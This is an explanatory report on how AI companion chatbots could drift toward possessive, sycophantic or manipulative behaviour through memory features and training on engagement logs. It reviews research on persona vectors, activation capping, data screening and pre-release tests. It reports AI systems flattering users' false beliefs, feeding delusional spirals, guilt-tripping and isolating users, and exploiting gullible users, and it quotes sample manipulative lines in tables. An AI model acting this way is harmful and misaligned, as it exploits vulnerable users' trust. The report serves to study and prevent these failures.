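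Memory can therefore give a rare remark a lasting effect. Suppose a model makes a jealous joke in 2% of sessions. If the model had no memory, a user would see about two in a hundred sessions and probably forget them. With memory, a single joke could start the loop, and the chance of at least one in that many sessions is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

Some evidence from real users suggests that text alone can carry a persona. In interviews for *Large Language Lovers* (2026), people described moving a companion to another company's model by copying over its memory logs and custom instructions. One found that the companion talked much as before, though a little less poetically. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into new chats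 and kept revising it.

Models may also give too much weight to what the software retrieves. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, totalling 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on something outside the current thread. Yet when the researchers presented earlier messages to a model as "memories", it referred to them 10 to 14 percentage points more often, including in replies where they weren't needed. AI systems that built profiles of the users also inferred more than the users had revealed. A line about Mira's jealousy could similarly overstate what happened and come up when the user has only said hello.

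### What memory does to sycophancy

The best controlled evidence on memory concerns the user's mistakes, not the companion's traits. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief about science, medicine or morality. They then gave five models a related question, either with the full earlier chat or with the entries that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

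| What the model received | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |

The memories and the full chat came from the same conversation, so the extra sycophancy must have come from how the systems extracted and presented the memories. Bensal and colleagues mainly blame extraction, which tended to keep the user's belief and drop the context that corrected it. With Mem0, sycophancy on moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or challenged the user's mistake. But when the user had admitted the mistake, sycophancy with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

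Replacing Mem0's entries with prose summaries that covered both speakers also reduced sycophancy on moral questions, from 41.0% to 12.8%, and slightly improved the model's recall of facts. But these summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect them to get worse as contradictions accumulate, which is a serious limitation for a companion that someone talks to for months.

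The effect also appears with real conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice about ten situations in which a Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person was in the wrong. Giving the models a memory profile distilled from a student's chats raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT 4.1 Mini. Giving them the original chats raised it by only 12, 2 and 4 points, respectively.

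Part of that difference may come from the instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profiles but not the chats. The results also varied by model. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profiles or the chats, while Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic only with the chats.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller average effect across 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. The user's own profile added only 1.8 points when a long conversation with the same user separated it from the question. An app that inserts fresh memories just before each reply may therefore strengthen their influence.

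Together, these results make it very likely that memory increases sycophancy in some products, as OpenAI reported seeing in some cases, but they don't show that memory makes a companion possessive. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of memory-driven sycophancy: agreeing with a stored belief, flattering the user's self-image, and deferring to claimed expertise. All three involve information stored about the user. A line such as "Mira is possessive" describes the companion, and nobody has tested such lines in the same way.

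### Long conversations and the Assistant Axis

A persona can also shift within a single conversation, even without a memory feature. In January 2026, Lu and colleagues reported testing this in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They first needed a scale to measure how far a model had moved from its default persona.

The researchers chose 275 roles, including consultant, gamer and ghost, with five prompts for each. A model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 replies per role, and gave another 1,200 replies as its ordinary self. After discarding replies that did not take on the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each role and calculated

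v = (average as the assistant) − (average across the roles).

The arrow v is the Assistant Axis. Consultant and reviewer personas score high along it, close to the default assistant, while ghost and bard personas score low.

Other language models then played users with invented backstories, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed near their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. This pattern held whichever of three language models played the user.

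In the same study, Lu and colleagues found that the content of a user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation (R²) in the position of the model's next reply on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This complicates the natural conclusion that emotional talk wears down the default persona turn by turn.

Suppose a tearful message always puts the model at 2 on the axis and a practical one always puts it at 8. If three tearful messages arrive in a row, the second and third cause no change, but a tearful message after a practical one causes a change of −6. The latest message therefore predicts the position perfectly and the change poorly, which is roughly what the researchers found. If each tearful message instead moved the model down by 1, the latest message would predict the change well and the position poorly.

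The results therefore fit a model that mostly responds afresh to each message. In one conversation, a user got Qwen to play a broker of inside information, then asked several practical questions. These moved the model back towards its assistant persona, and by the end it refused a harmful request in half of the repeated runs. For Mira, this suggests that changing the subject could undo much of the drift within a conversation, unless a memory feature has already stored it.

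Fifteen turns is a short conversation for a companion, and the models had no character description. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models characters to play for more than 100 rounds. The replies became more like those of a model with no assigned persona, especially when the model also had a task to complete. A long chat could therefore make Mira blander and more like an office assistant, with no jealousy.

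Reminders can slow the fading. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), restating the persona on every turn prevented every measured failure in 20 sessions. Without the restatement, a model that had just had a persona-rich conversation with a person kept its identity in all 20 sessions, but one that had only exchanged a single automated status message failed in all ten. Memory can serve as a reminder too. *AI YOU Town* tested characters in a 100-turn game of accusation and persuasion, and refreshing a stored persona record reduced drift in three of four models. If the record described Mira as possessive, refreshing it would presumably keep her possessive just as well.

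### Escalation when the chatbot's rule stays the same

Even if a model responds mostly to the latest message, a conversation can escalate because the user changes. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of this process in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In a delusional spiral, a person talking to a chatbot becomes more and more confident in a false belief.

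The simulated user starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round, the user voices one of them with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The bot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth, and reports on one. With probability π, it sycophantically reports whatever best supports what the user just said, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.

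The user then updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the correct way to adjust confidence for new evidence. A user who trusts the bot multiplies the odds of the false claim by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, after a report that supports it, and divides them by 1.5 after a report against it. One supporting report raises their confidence in the claim from 50% to 60%, so they are more likely to voice it in the next round and receive more support. Starting from 50%, their confidence passes 99% once supporting reports outnumber opposing ones by 12.

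Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every rate of sycophancy they tested. Half the users became at least 99% confident in the false claim when the bot was always sycophantic, compared with almost none when it was impartial. Even when the bot was sycophantic only 10% of the time, spirals were significantly more common than with the impartial one.

Restricting the bot to true statements reduced spirals but didn't eliminate them. Only 40% of the facts support the false claim, but a sycophantic bot can choose between two facts, and there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one supports it. Warning users that the bot might be sycophantic also helped. They usually noticed extreme sycophancy, but a moderately sycophantic bot still caused more spirals than an impartial one.

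The bot follows the same rule in every round, and only the user's belief changes. The bot might seem to be drifting to someone reading the transcript, because its messages support the false claim more and more often. The simulations show that this can happen, but they don't estimate how often it does. Real users don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, and real companions do more than report facts.

Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the real conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly general-purpose ones. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages.

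This fits the idea that chatbots follow the user's lead, but the user and chatbot could also influence each other. People who were already deeply involved may have both written more romantic messages and chatted for longer. The participants were also chosen because something had gone wrong, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. Whatever the cause of the correlation, an engagement log in which long conversations count as successes would contain a disproportionate amount of romance.

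### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also looked for a way to stop drift while the model is running. They first tested whether distance from the assistant is correlated with harmful behaviour. They assigned a model a role, asked an unrelated question, measured how far its reply was from the assistant, and then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

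That correlation is moderate, with distance accounting for about 15 to 27% of the variation in harm. The role itself also matters, since an angel and a demon are similarly far from the assistant but the demon gives more harmful replies. Because the researchers assigned the roles, the correlation is only indirect evidence about models that drift on their own.

Their remedy, activation capping, stops the model's score on the axis from falling below a set minimum:

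h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here h is the model's activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, h · v is the score and τ is the minimum. If the score is above τ, the last term is zero and the activation stays the same. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of v to bring the score up to τ. For example, let v be (0.8, 0.6) and τ be 3. An activation of (1, 2) scores 2, which is 1 too low, so the formula moves it to (1.8, 2.6), which scores 3. An activation of (3, 2) scores 3.6 and is unchanged.

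The researchers applied the cap to several layers of Qwen and Llama at once. They tested it on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers by giving the model a persona, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also changed some alarming conversations. Llama had encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind, but with the cap it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

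A companion company may not be able to use this method, because its product is meant to depart from the default persona. The researchers set τ at about the assistant's average score, so a capped model would play Mira and Count Varro from close to the assistant's usual position. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identifies internal features that move a model between assistant and role-play, and steering them also shifts the model along a similar axis. A cap might therefore suppress harmless storytelling along with the drift.

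None of the tests measured how well the capped models played characters. Qwen still took on the role of the inside-information broker but refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives, so capping evidently leaves some role-play ability intact. A company might do better to measure each character's normal range and cap only what falls outside it. That would restrict Varro less than Mira, but nobody appears to have tried it.

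### Four weeks with the same chatbot

Repeated use doesn't necessarily make a chatbot clingier. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation from three services. Its GPT-4.1 data consist of 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked to the chatbot weekly for four weeks. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions and had only minimal instructions, so these conversations are closer to companion use than the simulated ones.

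A language model sorted the users' messages into five states, such as distress with an internal cause, and the chatbots' replies into seven types, such as advice or a follow-up question. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would best explain the observed behaviour. They aimed to estimate π(a | s), the probability of reply type a when the user is in state s. The method does not reveal what reward a company used in training.

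When users expressed internal distress, the estimated probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question fell by 8.3 percentage points a week, or about 25 points between the first week and the fourth. The probability that it would set a boundary, challenge what the user had said or refer them to outside help rose by 3.7 points a week. Of these replies, 55% set boundaries, 37% made referrals and 8% challenged the user.

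The mix of user states did not change detectably from week to week, so it does not explain the trend. But there was no comparison group without memory, and users may have disclosed more as the weeks went on. The study shows that a chatbot's behaviour can shift over a month of use, but not that memory caused the shift. The shift was also the opposite of clinging. A referral may be what someone in distress needs, though a person who had come to rely on the chatbot's questions might experience the change as withdrawal.

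The results for Replika are much weaker, because they come from only 47 donated conversations. Users with a strong bond to their companion received 28 percentage points more advice when something external had upset them. Chu, Wu and colleagues call this accommodation and treat it as exploratory. It isn't evidence that Replika challenged attached users less. The software that labelled the replies also missed about seven in ten of those that human readers classed as boundaries, pushback or referrals, so it would have been hard to detect a change in how often Replika challenged people.

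### From one user's memory to everyone's model

If an app's memory feature makes Mira jealous with one user, nobody else is affected until the company trains on the chats. Suppose the app has 1,000 users and Mira has become jealous with 20 of them. If those 20 each send five times as many messages as other users, partly because they keep arguing with her, then 2% of users would account for about 9% of the logs (100 of every 1,080 messages). A user signal based on quick replies would mark many of their arguments as successes.

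As with character descriptions, what the model learns would then depend on what the company stores with each reply. If the training example leaves out the memory "Mira is possessive", the model learns that a warm, easygoing companion asks where the user has been. Keeping the memories is also risky, because in simulations, notes about users allowed a model to single out gameable users.

After that training, a new user with an empty memory could meet a possessive Mira, even if the original 20 users had deleted every stored entry. The two loops could also strengthen each other. If training raised the share of sessions with a jealous remark from 2% to 6%, the chance that a user would see at least one in their first 20 sessions would rise from 33% to 71%. The memory feature could then turn a remark into a trait for more users, and more chats with jealous remarks would be available for the next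 round of training.

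## Can drift be predicted or seen inside the model?

Drift can be predicted and seen inside the model to some extent. A company with access to its model's weights can measure how strongly a trait such as possessiveness appears in the activations. It can use that measurement to estimate which logged replies would strengthen the trait if the model were trained on them, and to reduce the trait. Laboratory fine-tuning experiments give some support to all three techniques, but nobody appears to have published a test on a companion app's logs.

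### From a description to a score

Lambert explains that building a persona vector starts with a plain-language description of a trait. For Mira, the developer might write, "The companion treats the user's time and affection as its own property." A language model turns this description into pairs of instructions, one to show the trait and one to show its opposite. The companion model then answers the same questions under both.

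In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. Another language model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only replies that passed on both scores.

The developer then averages the activations over the words of each reply and subtracts the average for easygoing replies from the average for possessive ones, as in the earlier example of dots on graph paper. The result is a vector. The developer repeats this at several layers and keeps the vector that changes the model's behaviour most when added to its activations.

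To score a new reply, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) averages the reply's activations in the same way and takes their dot product with the vector. Suppose the possessiveness vector is the arrow from the graph-paper example, (0.6, 0.8), and the average scores are −0.2 for easygoing replies and 4.8 for possessive ones. A user mentions dinner plans and Mira writes "Who with?", which a friend might also ask. The model processes this reply as three pieces, with activations (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 3). Their average is (2, 2), so the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8. That is three-fifths of the way from the easygoing average to the possessive one.

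Vectors for traits of this kind seem to work. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) took two open models and extracted vectors for 53 traits, including enmeshment, a clinical term for a relationship with blurred boundaries. Enmeshment was among the five traits that steering increased most in Qwen3-8B, and excessive validation was among the top five in gpt-oss-20b.

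The method fails if the model won't write the bad examples. When the instructions contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused, so there was nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a public version of the model fine-tuned to be less scrupulous, and the vector worked in the original model. A company whose model refuses to write coercive lines for Mira might need a similar workaround.

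### Comparing versions and conversations

Before releasing a new version, the company can give the old and new versions the same few hundred messages and compare their average scores. The same vector may work for several versions built on one base model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors extracted very early in pretraining still steered the finished model, although the corresponding directions had changed considerably by then.

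The company can also score every reply in a long chat. The Assistant Axis would place Mira away from the default assistant both when she sulks and when she tells a ghost story, whereas a possessiveness vector should respond mainly to the sulking.

The choice of messages matters in either case. Su and colleagues trained models to show a bad trait after a short cue, and the models hardly showed it otherwise, so a comparison on messages without the cue would probably have found little. For a companion, the messages should include goodbyes, break-ups and mentions of other people.

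### Which logged replies would teach possessiveness?

A high score doesn't mean that a reply would change the model, which may already write such replies. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore test a measure that subtracts the score of the model's own reply to the same conversation:

projection difference = v · a(x, y) − v · a(x, y′).

Here x is the conversation, y is the logged reply, y′ is the reply the model would have written, and a is the average activation over a reply. These scores are invented:

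| Logged reply | Its score | Model's own reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira: "You always leave when it gets nice." | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Count Varro, with his description: "The door is locked." | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.3 |
| Count Varro, without his description: "The door is locked." | 4.3 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

The vampire scores higher than Mira because the vector detects possessive language whether or not a user requested it. Subtracting the score of the model's own reply helps only if the model is given Varro's description, since it then writes a similar threat. The software should therefore score each reply with the same text that will accompany it in training. If the company plans to drop the descriptions, the large difference in the last row is a correct warning.

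Companion logs call for narrower traits than "evil". *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes companions that send anxious messages, express distress when the user is offline and react badly to other relationships. Three vectors would cover much of this:

| Trait | Example | Contrasting example |
|---|---|---|
| Possessiveness | "Why does Priya get your Friday?" | "Friday with Priya! I want to hear everything." |
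| Guilt-inducing | "Go on, then. I'll sit here in the dark." | "Sleep well. I loved hearing about the wedding." |
| Isolating | "Your friends will never get you like I do." | "Your friends would love to hear this too." |

The contrasting replies need to be as affectionate as the replies that show the trait. If they were brisk, the vector would partly measure warmth, and screening would remove Mira's kindest replies. The wording of the instructions also matters, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that different ways of eliciting a trait brought out different aspects of it.

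Some replies will be hard to classify however carefully the developer defines the traits. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when her parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. That could be comfort or an early step in turning her against them.

The company must also decide which model supplies the baseline reply. To predict what training will change, it should use the model that training starts from. But suppose it repeatedly fine-tunes its latest version, and each batch of logs scores 1 point higher on possessiveness than the current model. No single batch looks alarming, but after four rounds the model could be 4 points more possessive than the original. Scoring the logs against the original model as well would reveal the trend.

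### How well does screening work?

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or wrong maths solutions. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores and trained again. Projection difference worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour being tested, as with medical advice, but was less reliable for maths mistakes. It might therefore predict guilt-tripping in a model trained on logs of goodbyes better than it predicts side effects that less closely resemble the training data.

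They compared projection difference with influence functions, which estimate how each training example changes the weights and, through them, later behaviour. Scoring 1,000 examples took about 1,160 seconds with influence functions and 142 with projection difference. A simpler filter that leaves out the model's own reply took 57 seconds, but it would flag Varro even with his description.

The simpler filter did well on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people. Training on all the English data raised a model's "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, and the model scored the same on a test of conversational ability. This is modest evidence because the harm was slight even without filtering, but it does come from human conversations.

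In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find features that separated preferred replies from rejected ones in a public preference dataset, which is more like an engagement log. A companion company could similarly compare replies that users answered within ten minutes with replies they ignored. If expressions of loneliness were much more common in the replies users answered, training on that signal would probably reward them.

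This approach doesn't require naming the trait beforehand, and it suggests several remedies. In a controlled test, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data to teach traits such as conflict avoidance. They then tried deleting the relevant words, adding an instruction that explained the trait, steering during training, and subtracting a trait score from the reward. Deleting words was less reliable for broad traits. Possessiveness is probably one of these, since a possessive question like "Who with?" contains no obvious word to delete.

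### Tracing harm back to its source

A company without such tools might remove conversations about captivity, abuse and villains. In August 2026 experiments, Vetter and colleagues trained models on web pages about villains, and the results cast doubt on this approach.

The researchers first trained two copies of each of four open models, one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and the other on sound advice in the same field. They ran both copies on the same 44 prompts and used sparse autoencoders to see which features differed. Training on harmful advice strengthened features for jailbreaks (attempts to free a chatbot from its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. It weakened features for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity.

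Some of these changes would be poor warning signs in a companion model. Teaching a model to play Mira could strengthen role-play and weaken its identity as an assistant without doing any harm. An increase in manipulation or worse responses to users in crisis would be more worrying.

The researchers chose 126 features that looked relevant and strengthened them one at a time in well-behaved models. Twenty-five produced coherent misaligned answers. The strongest, the Gemma 3 feature that reached 62%, represents a harmful jailbreak persona. In Qwen, the strongest feature reached only 16%, less than fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced. How far a feature had shifted during training did not predict how much harm it caused when strengthened, so a company that watched only the largest shifts could miss harmful features.

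Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated these features, to see what sort of writing the features represent. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and coercive control, and a lot of sarcastic commentary. They then cleaned up the documents, paired them with invented user requests, and fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 of them. The highest rate of misaligned answers in any run was 4.6%, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent.

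The result changed when GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training Gemma 3 on those pairs made up to 10.4% of its answers misaligned, with under 10% incoherent. With pairs inspired by random documents, misaligned answers reached 4.0% under the same training settings. The topic therefore contributed to the harm, but had much less effect in the original human writing.

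Screening by topic alone would therefore make mistakes in both directions. It could discard a user's account of leaving an abusive partner and keep a conversation about ferns in which Mira sulks. The fern conversation is closer to the data that caused harm, because a model wrote Mira's reply and training presents it as the right way to answer a user. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing mattered more. If the phrasing mattered more, companion logs are a particular concern, because models write the replies in them.

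Screening replies by how harmful they look is also imperfect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad career advice, and 45% of its answers to broader questions were then misaligned. Removing the fifth of the examples with the highest influence scores lowered this to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference. The classifier was excellent at separating bad advice from good, but worse at identifying which bad advice would do the most damage.

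### Steering during and after training

If a released model is already possessive, the company can subtract a multiple of the vector from the model's activations as it generates text. Lambert notes that the limits of this method are unclear, and that increasing the multiple may eventually weaken the effect.

The best evidence that steering can control a relational trait with real users comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a vector for relationship-seeking, which covers warmth, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience, and applied it to Llama 3.1 at five strengths. A check with 297 people confirmed that the trait rose steadily with steering strength while the replies stayed coherent.

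In one of the two trials, 2,028 British adults talked to the model every weekday for four weeks. At first, they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Their sadness at ending the conversations grew over the month. Attachment was greatest at moderate strengths of relationship-seeking, so an alarm that responded only to extreme scores could miss the version people become most attached to.

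Steering can also be done during training, but it has to push toward the trait instead of away from it. The company adds the possessiveness vector while the model learns from the logs, then removes it. Because the vector already supplies the trait, there is less pressure on the weights to encode it, much as an explanatory instruction limited the spread of Spanish in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Steering away from the trait during training may have the opposite effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which this raised broad misalignment from about 24% to 51%, though with only one run per condition.

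*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found that adding the vector during training gave only partial protection. Fine-tuning three models on sycophantic replies brought sycophancy to between 89% and 100%. The strongest steering reduced it to 28% in Llama, but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models.

Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests. Steering with a vector for made-up facts lowered compliance on one test by 39 to 85 percentage points. Steering with the sycophancy vector raised Llama's compliance on that test from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered it on another. General knowledge scores barely moved, so a company that checked only those would have missed these changes. A company that steered against possessiveness would need to check separately that Mira still refused dangerous requests and recognised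 a crisis.

### What these methods can miss

All the methods that read activations require access to the weights, so outsiders can't use them on Replika or Character.AI. An auditor with only the training data could try to predict from the text how training will change the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on more than 5,000 questions about whether a given dataset would make a given model worse in a particular way. The best general-purpose model ranked a case where the failure appeared above one where it didn't 65% of the time, and a system trained for the task did so 80% of the time; guessing would score 50%. Filtering data with the trained system's help usually improved results on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

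A persona vector also measures only the trait someone chose to build it for. Vectors for possessiveness, guilt and isolation might not detect it if Mira began to flatter users' delusions. Many traits can be tested, but a full search over layers and strengths took Zeng and colleagues roughly 10 to 13 hours of computing per trait.

**The judge**, the language model that sorts the example replies, can introduce errors into the vector. If it labels "I'll miss you" as possessive, the vector will reflect that error, and testing the vector with the same judge could hide it. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to judge its own replies, though they found that its scores for another model's replies followed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits.

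Results **may not transfer** to a different model. Paulo and colleagues' influence scores worked best on the model that had produced them. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that the effects of personas on other models only moderately predicted their effects on a new one. A company that moves Mira to a new base model should extract her vectors again. Using one general misalignment vector instead would be risky because researchers dispute whether such a direction exists.

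Finally, an average can hide **harm to a few users**. If retraining raises Mira's possessiveness by 3 points with 2% of users and leaves it unchanged with everyone else, the overall average rises by only 0.06. The company would be more likely to notice if it examined the highest-scoring conversations and included the stored memories in the model's input. The memories matter because notes about users allowed Williams and colleagues' model to single out the gullible ones.

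## Which behavioural tests would catch drift before release?

A company would have the best chance of catching drift by running its old and new models through the same conversations and comparing their replies. No companion company appears to have published such a comparison. Existing benchmarks supply parts of one, but most test general-purpose assistants with simulated users. Behavioural tests can show that a model's character has changed, but not whether engagement logs caused the change.

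### The same conversations with both versions

The company keeps everything except the model the same, including the character descriptions, the user profiles and the scripts for what users say. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language missed the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained, so the judges should look for named behaviours in situations where a companion might go wrong. At least four belong in the test:

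| Situation | What the user does | What the judges count |
|---|---|---|
| Goodbye | Says goodnight, then repeats it | Guilt trips, threats, hints of a secret, ignoring the second goodnight |
| Refused intimacy | Turns down a flirtatious remark and asks to stay friends | Further advances, sulking, insults |
| Friends | Mentions dinner with Priya | Jealousy, running Priya down, asking the user to cancel |
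| Distress | Says he can't stop crying | Telling him to rely on the companion alone, missing signs of danger |

Each script runs on the old and new models, with and without stored memories. Suppose, using invented figures, that the old Mira guilt-trips users in 1% of goodbyes without memory and 3% with it, and the new Mira in 2% and 14%. The rate would rise by one percentage point in a test without memory, but by 11 for returning users. In the first run, both versions should receive identical memories, to isolate the effect of the new weights. In a second run, each version should write its own memories over several sessions, because a model may store a jealous remark as a persona trait.

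The judges see the character description and the conversation, in shuffled order, but not which version wrote the replies.

The old model also has to generate new replies for the comparison. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had current models write a new reply to each user message. GPT-4o showed delusion-linked behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of its new replies. The rate in the original replies, about two-thirds of which GPT-4o had also written, was 86.2%. The researchers expected a gap because they had picked the conversations for their harmful replies. If a company tested its new model on the old model's worst chats and compared the results with the logged replies, the new model could look safer even if it were no better.

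### How many chats are enough?

Random chats are an inefficient way to find harm that affects few people. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and the new model misbehaves with half of them and with nobody else. Harm then appears in 1% of random chats, and the chance that an audit of n chats finds none is

P(miss) = (1 − 0.01)ⁿ.

If harm appears in 1% of chats, an audit of 100 chats has a 37% chance of missing it. The company needs 299 chats for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it tests only vulnerable profiles, half the chats show harm, so five are enough: the chance that none of them shows it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

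This calculation holds only if the chats are independent. If the model always misbehaves with some vulnerable profiles and never with others, five chats with one profile reveal no more than a single chat, and the audit misses the harm half the time. The five chats should therefore use five different profiles.

It also assumes that the judge detects every case, which is optimistic because the labelling software that Chu, Wu and colleagues used missed most of the boundaries, pushback and referrals. A judge that caught 30% of harmful chats would raise the numbers needed from 299 to 998 for random chats, and from five to 19 for vulnerable profiles. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless chats would produce about six false alarms in an audit of 299, compared with about three real cases, so people would have to read every chat it flagged.

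One case of misbehaviour doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old model misbehaved with a quarter of vulnerable users and the new one does so with half. Testers would need about 4,700 random chats per version, or about 55 per version with vulnerable profiles, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

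The smaller samples are enough only if a company knows which users are vulnerable. Williams and colleagues' model learned to exploit users who liked red, and no tester would have thought to include them. A company therefore needs a large random sample of realistic profiles as well as a small targeted one.

### INTIMA

The best-known benchmark for companionship is INTIMA (Interactions and Machine Attachment). To build it, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) analysed 53 Reddit posts in which people described their bonds with chatbots. They identified 31 behaviours in these posts, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and used three language models to write 368 messages based on them.

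Four general-purpose models each replied once to every message. A Qwen model then graded the replies for four traits that encourage companionship (flattery, human-like claims, attempts to prolong the conversation and isolation from other people) and four that set boundaries. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries, Google's Gemma 3 most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Isolation was the rarest of the traits that encourage companionship.

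Kaffee and colleagues conclude that models set fewer boundaries when users are more vulnerable. This conclusion fits Claude Sonnet 4 better than it fits OpenAI's o3-mini, which set more boundaries than Claude when replying to vulnerable users.

INTIMA would miss much of what could go wrong with Mira. Each test is a single message to a model with no character to play, and the 31 behaviours don't include saying goodbye or refusing sex. INTIMA also counts human-like claims as encouraging companionship, although a companion has to make them to stay in character. A new version of Mira could be less human-like and more possessive but get the same score, so a company should compare each trait separately.

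Testers can easily add user profiles to INTIMA. For the bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Persona-Aware Boundary-Setting and Companionship-Reinforcing Behaviour in LLM Companions*, van der Velden (2026) gave two models INTIMA messages from users with seven different profiles. The models tried more often to prolong conversations with users who had vulnerable profiles but did not set firmer boundaries with them, though GPT-5.4-mini's behaviour varied little between profiles.

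### EMERGE

EMERGE (Domingues et al., November 2026) is closer to a version comparison because it measures how fine-tuning changes a model. Its 3,202 test items cover eight behaviours: toxic content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, made-up facts and sycophancy. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers, to separate the effect of the bad answers from that of fine-tuning in general.

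For each behaviour, the score is

Δ = (r_new − r_old) / (1 − r_old),

where r is the share of replies that show the behaviour. The score is the increase as a fraction of the largest increase possible. If deception rose from 60% to 77%, Δ would be 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Domingues and colleagues also asked the eight questions that earlier studies had used to measure emergent misalignment. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of EMERGE's eight behaviours. A single misalignment score for Mira could similarly hide a rise in one behaviour.

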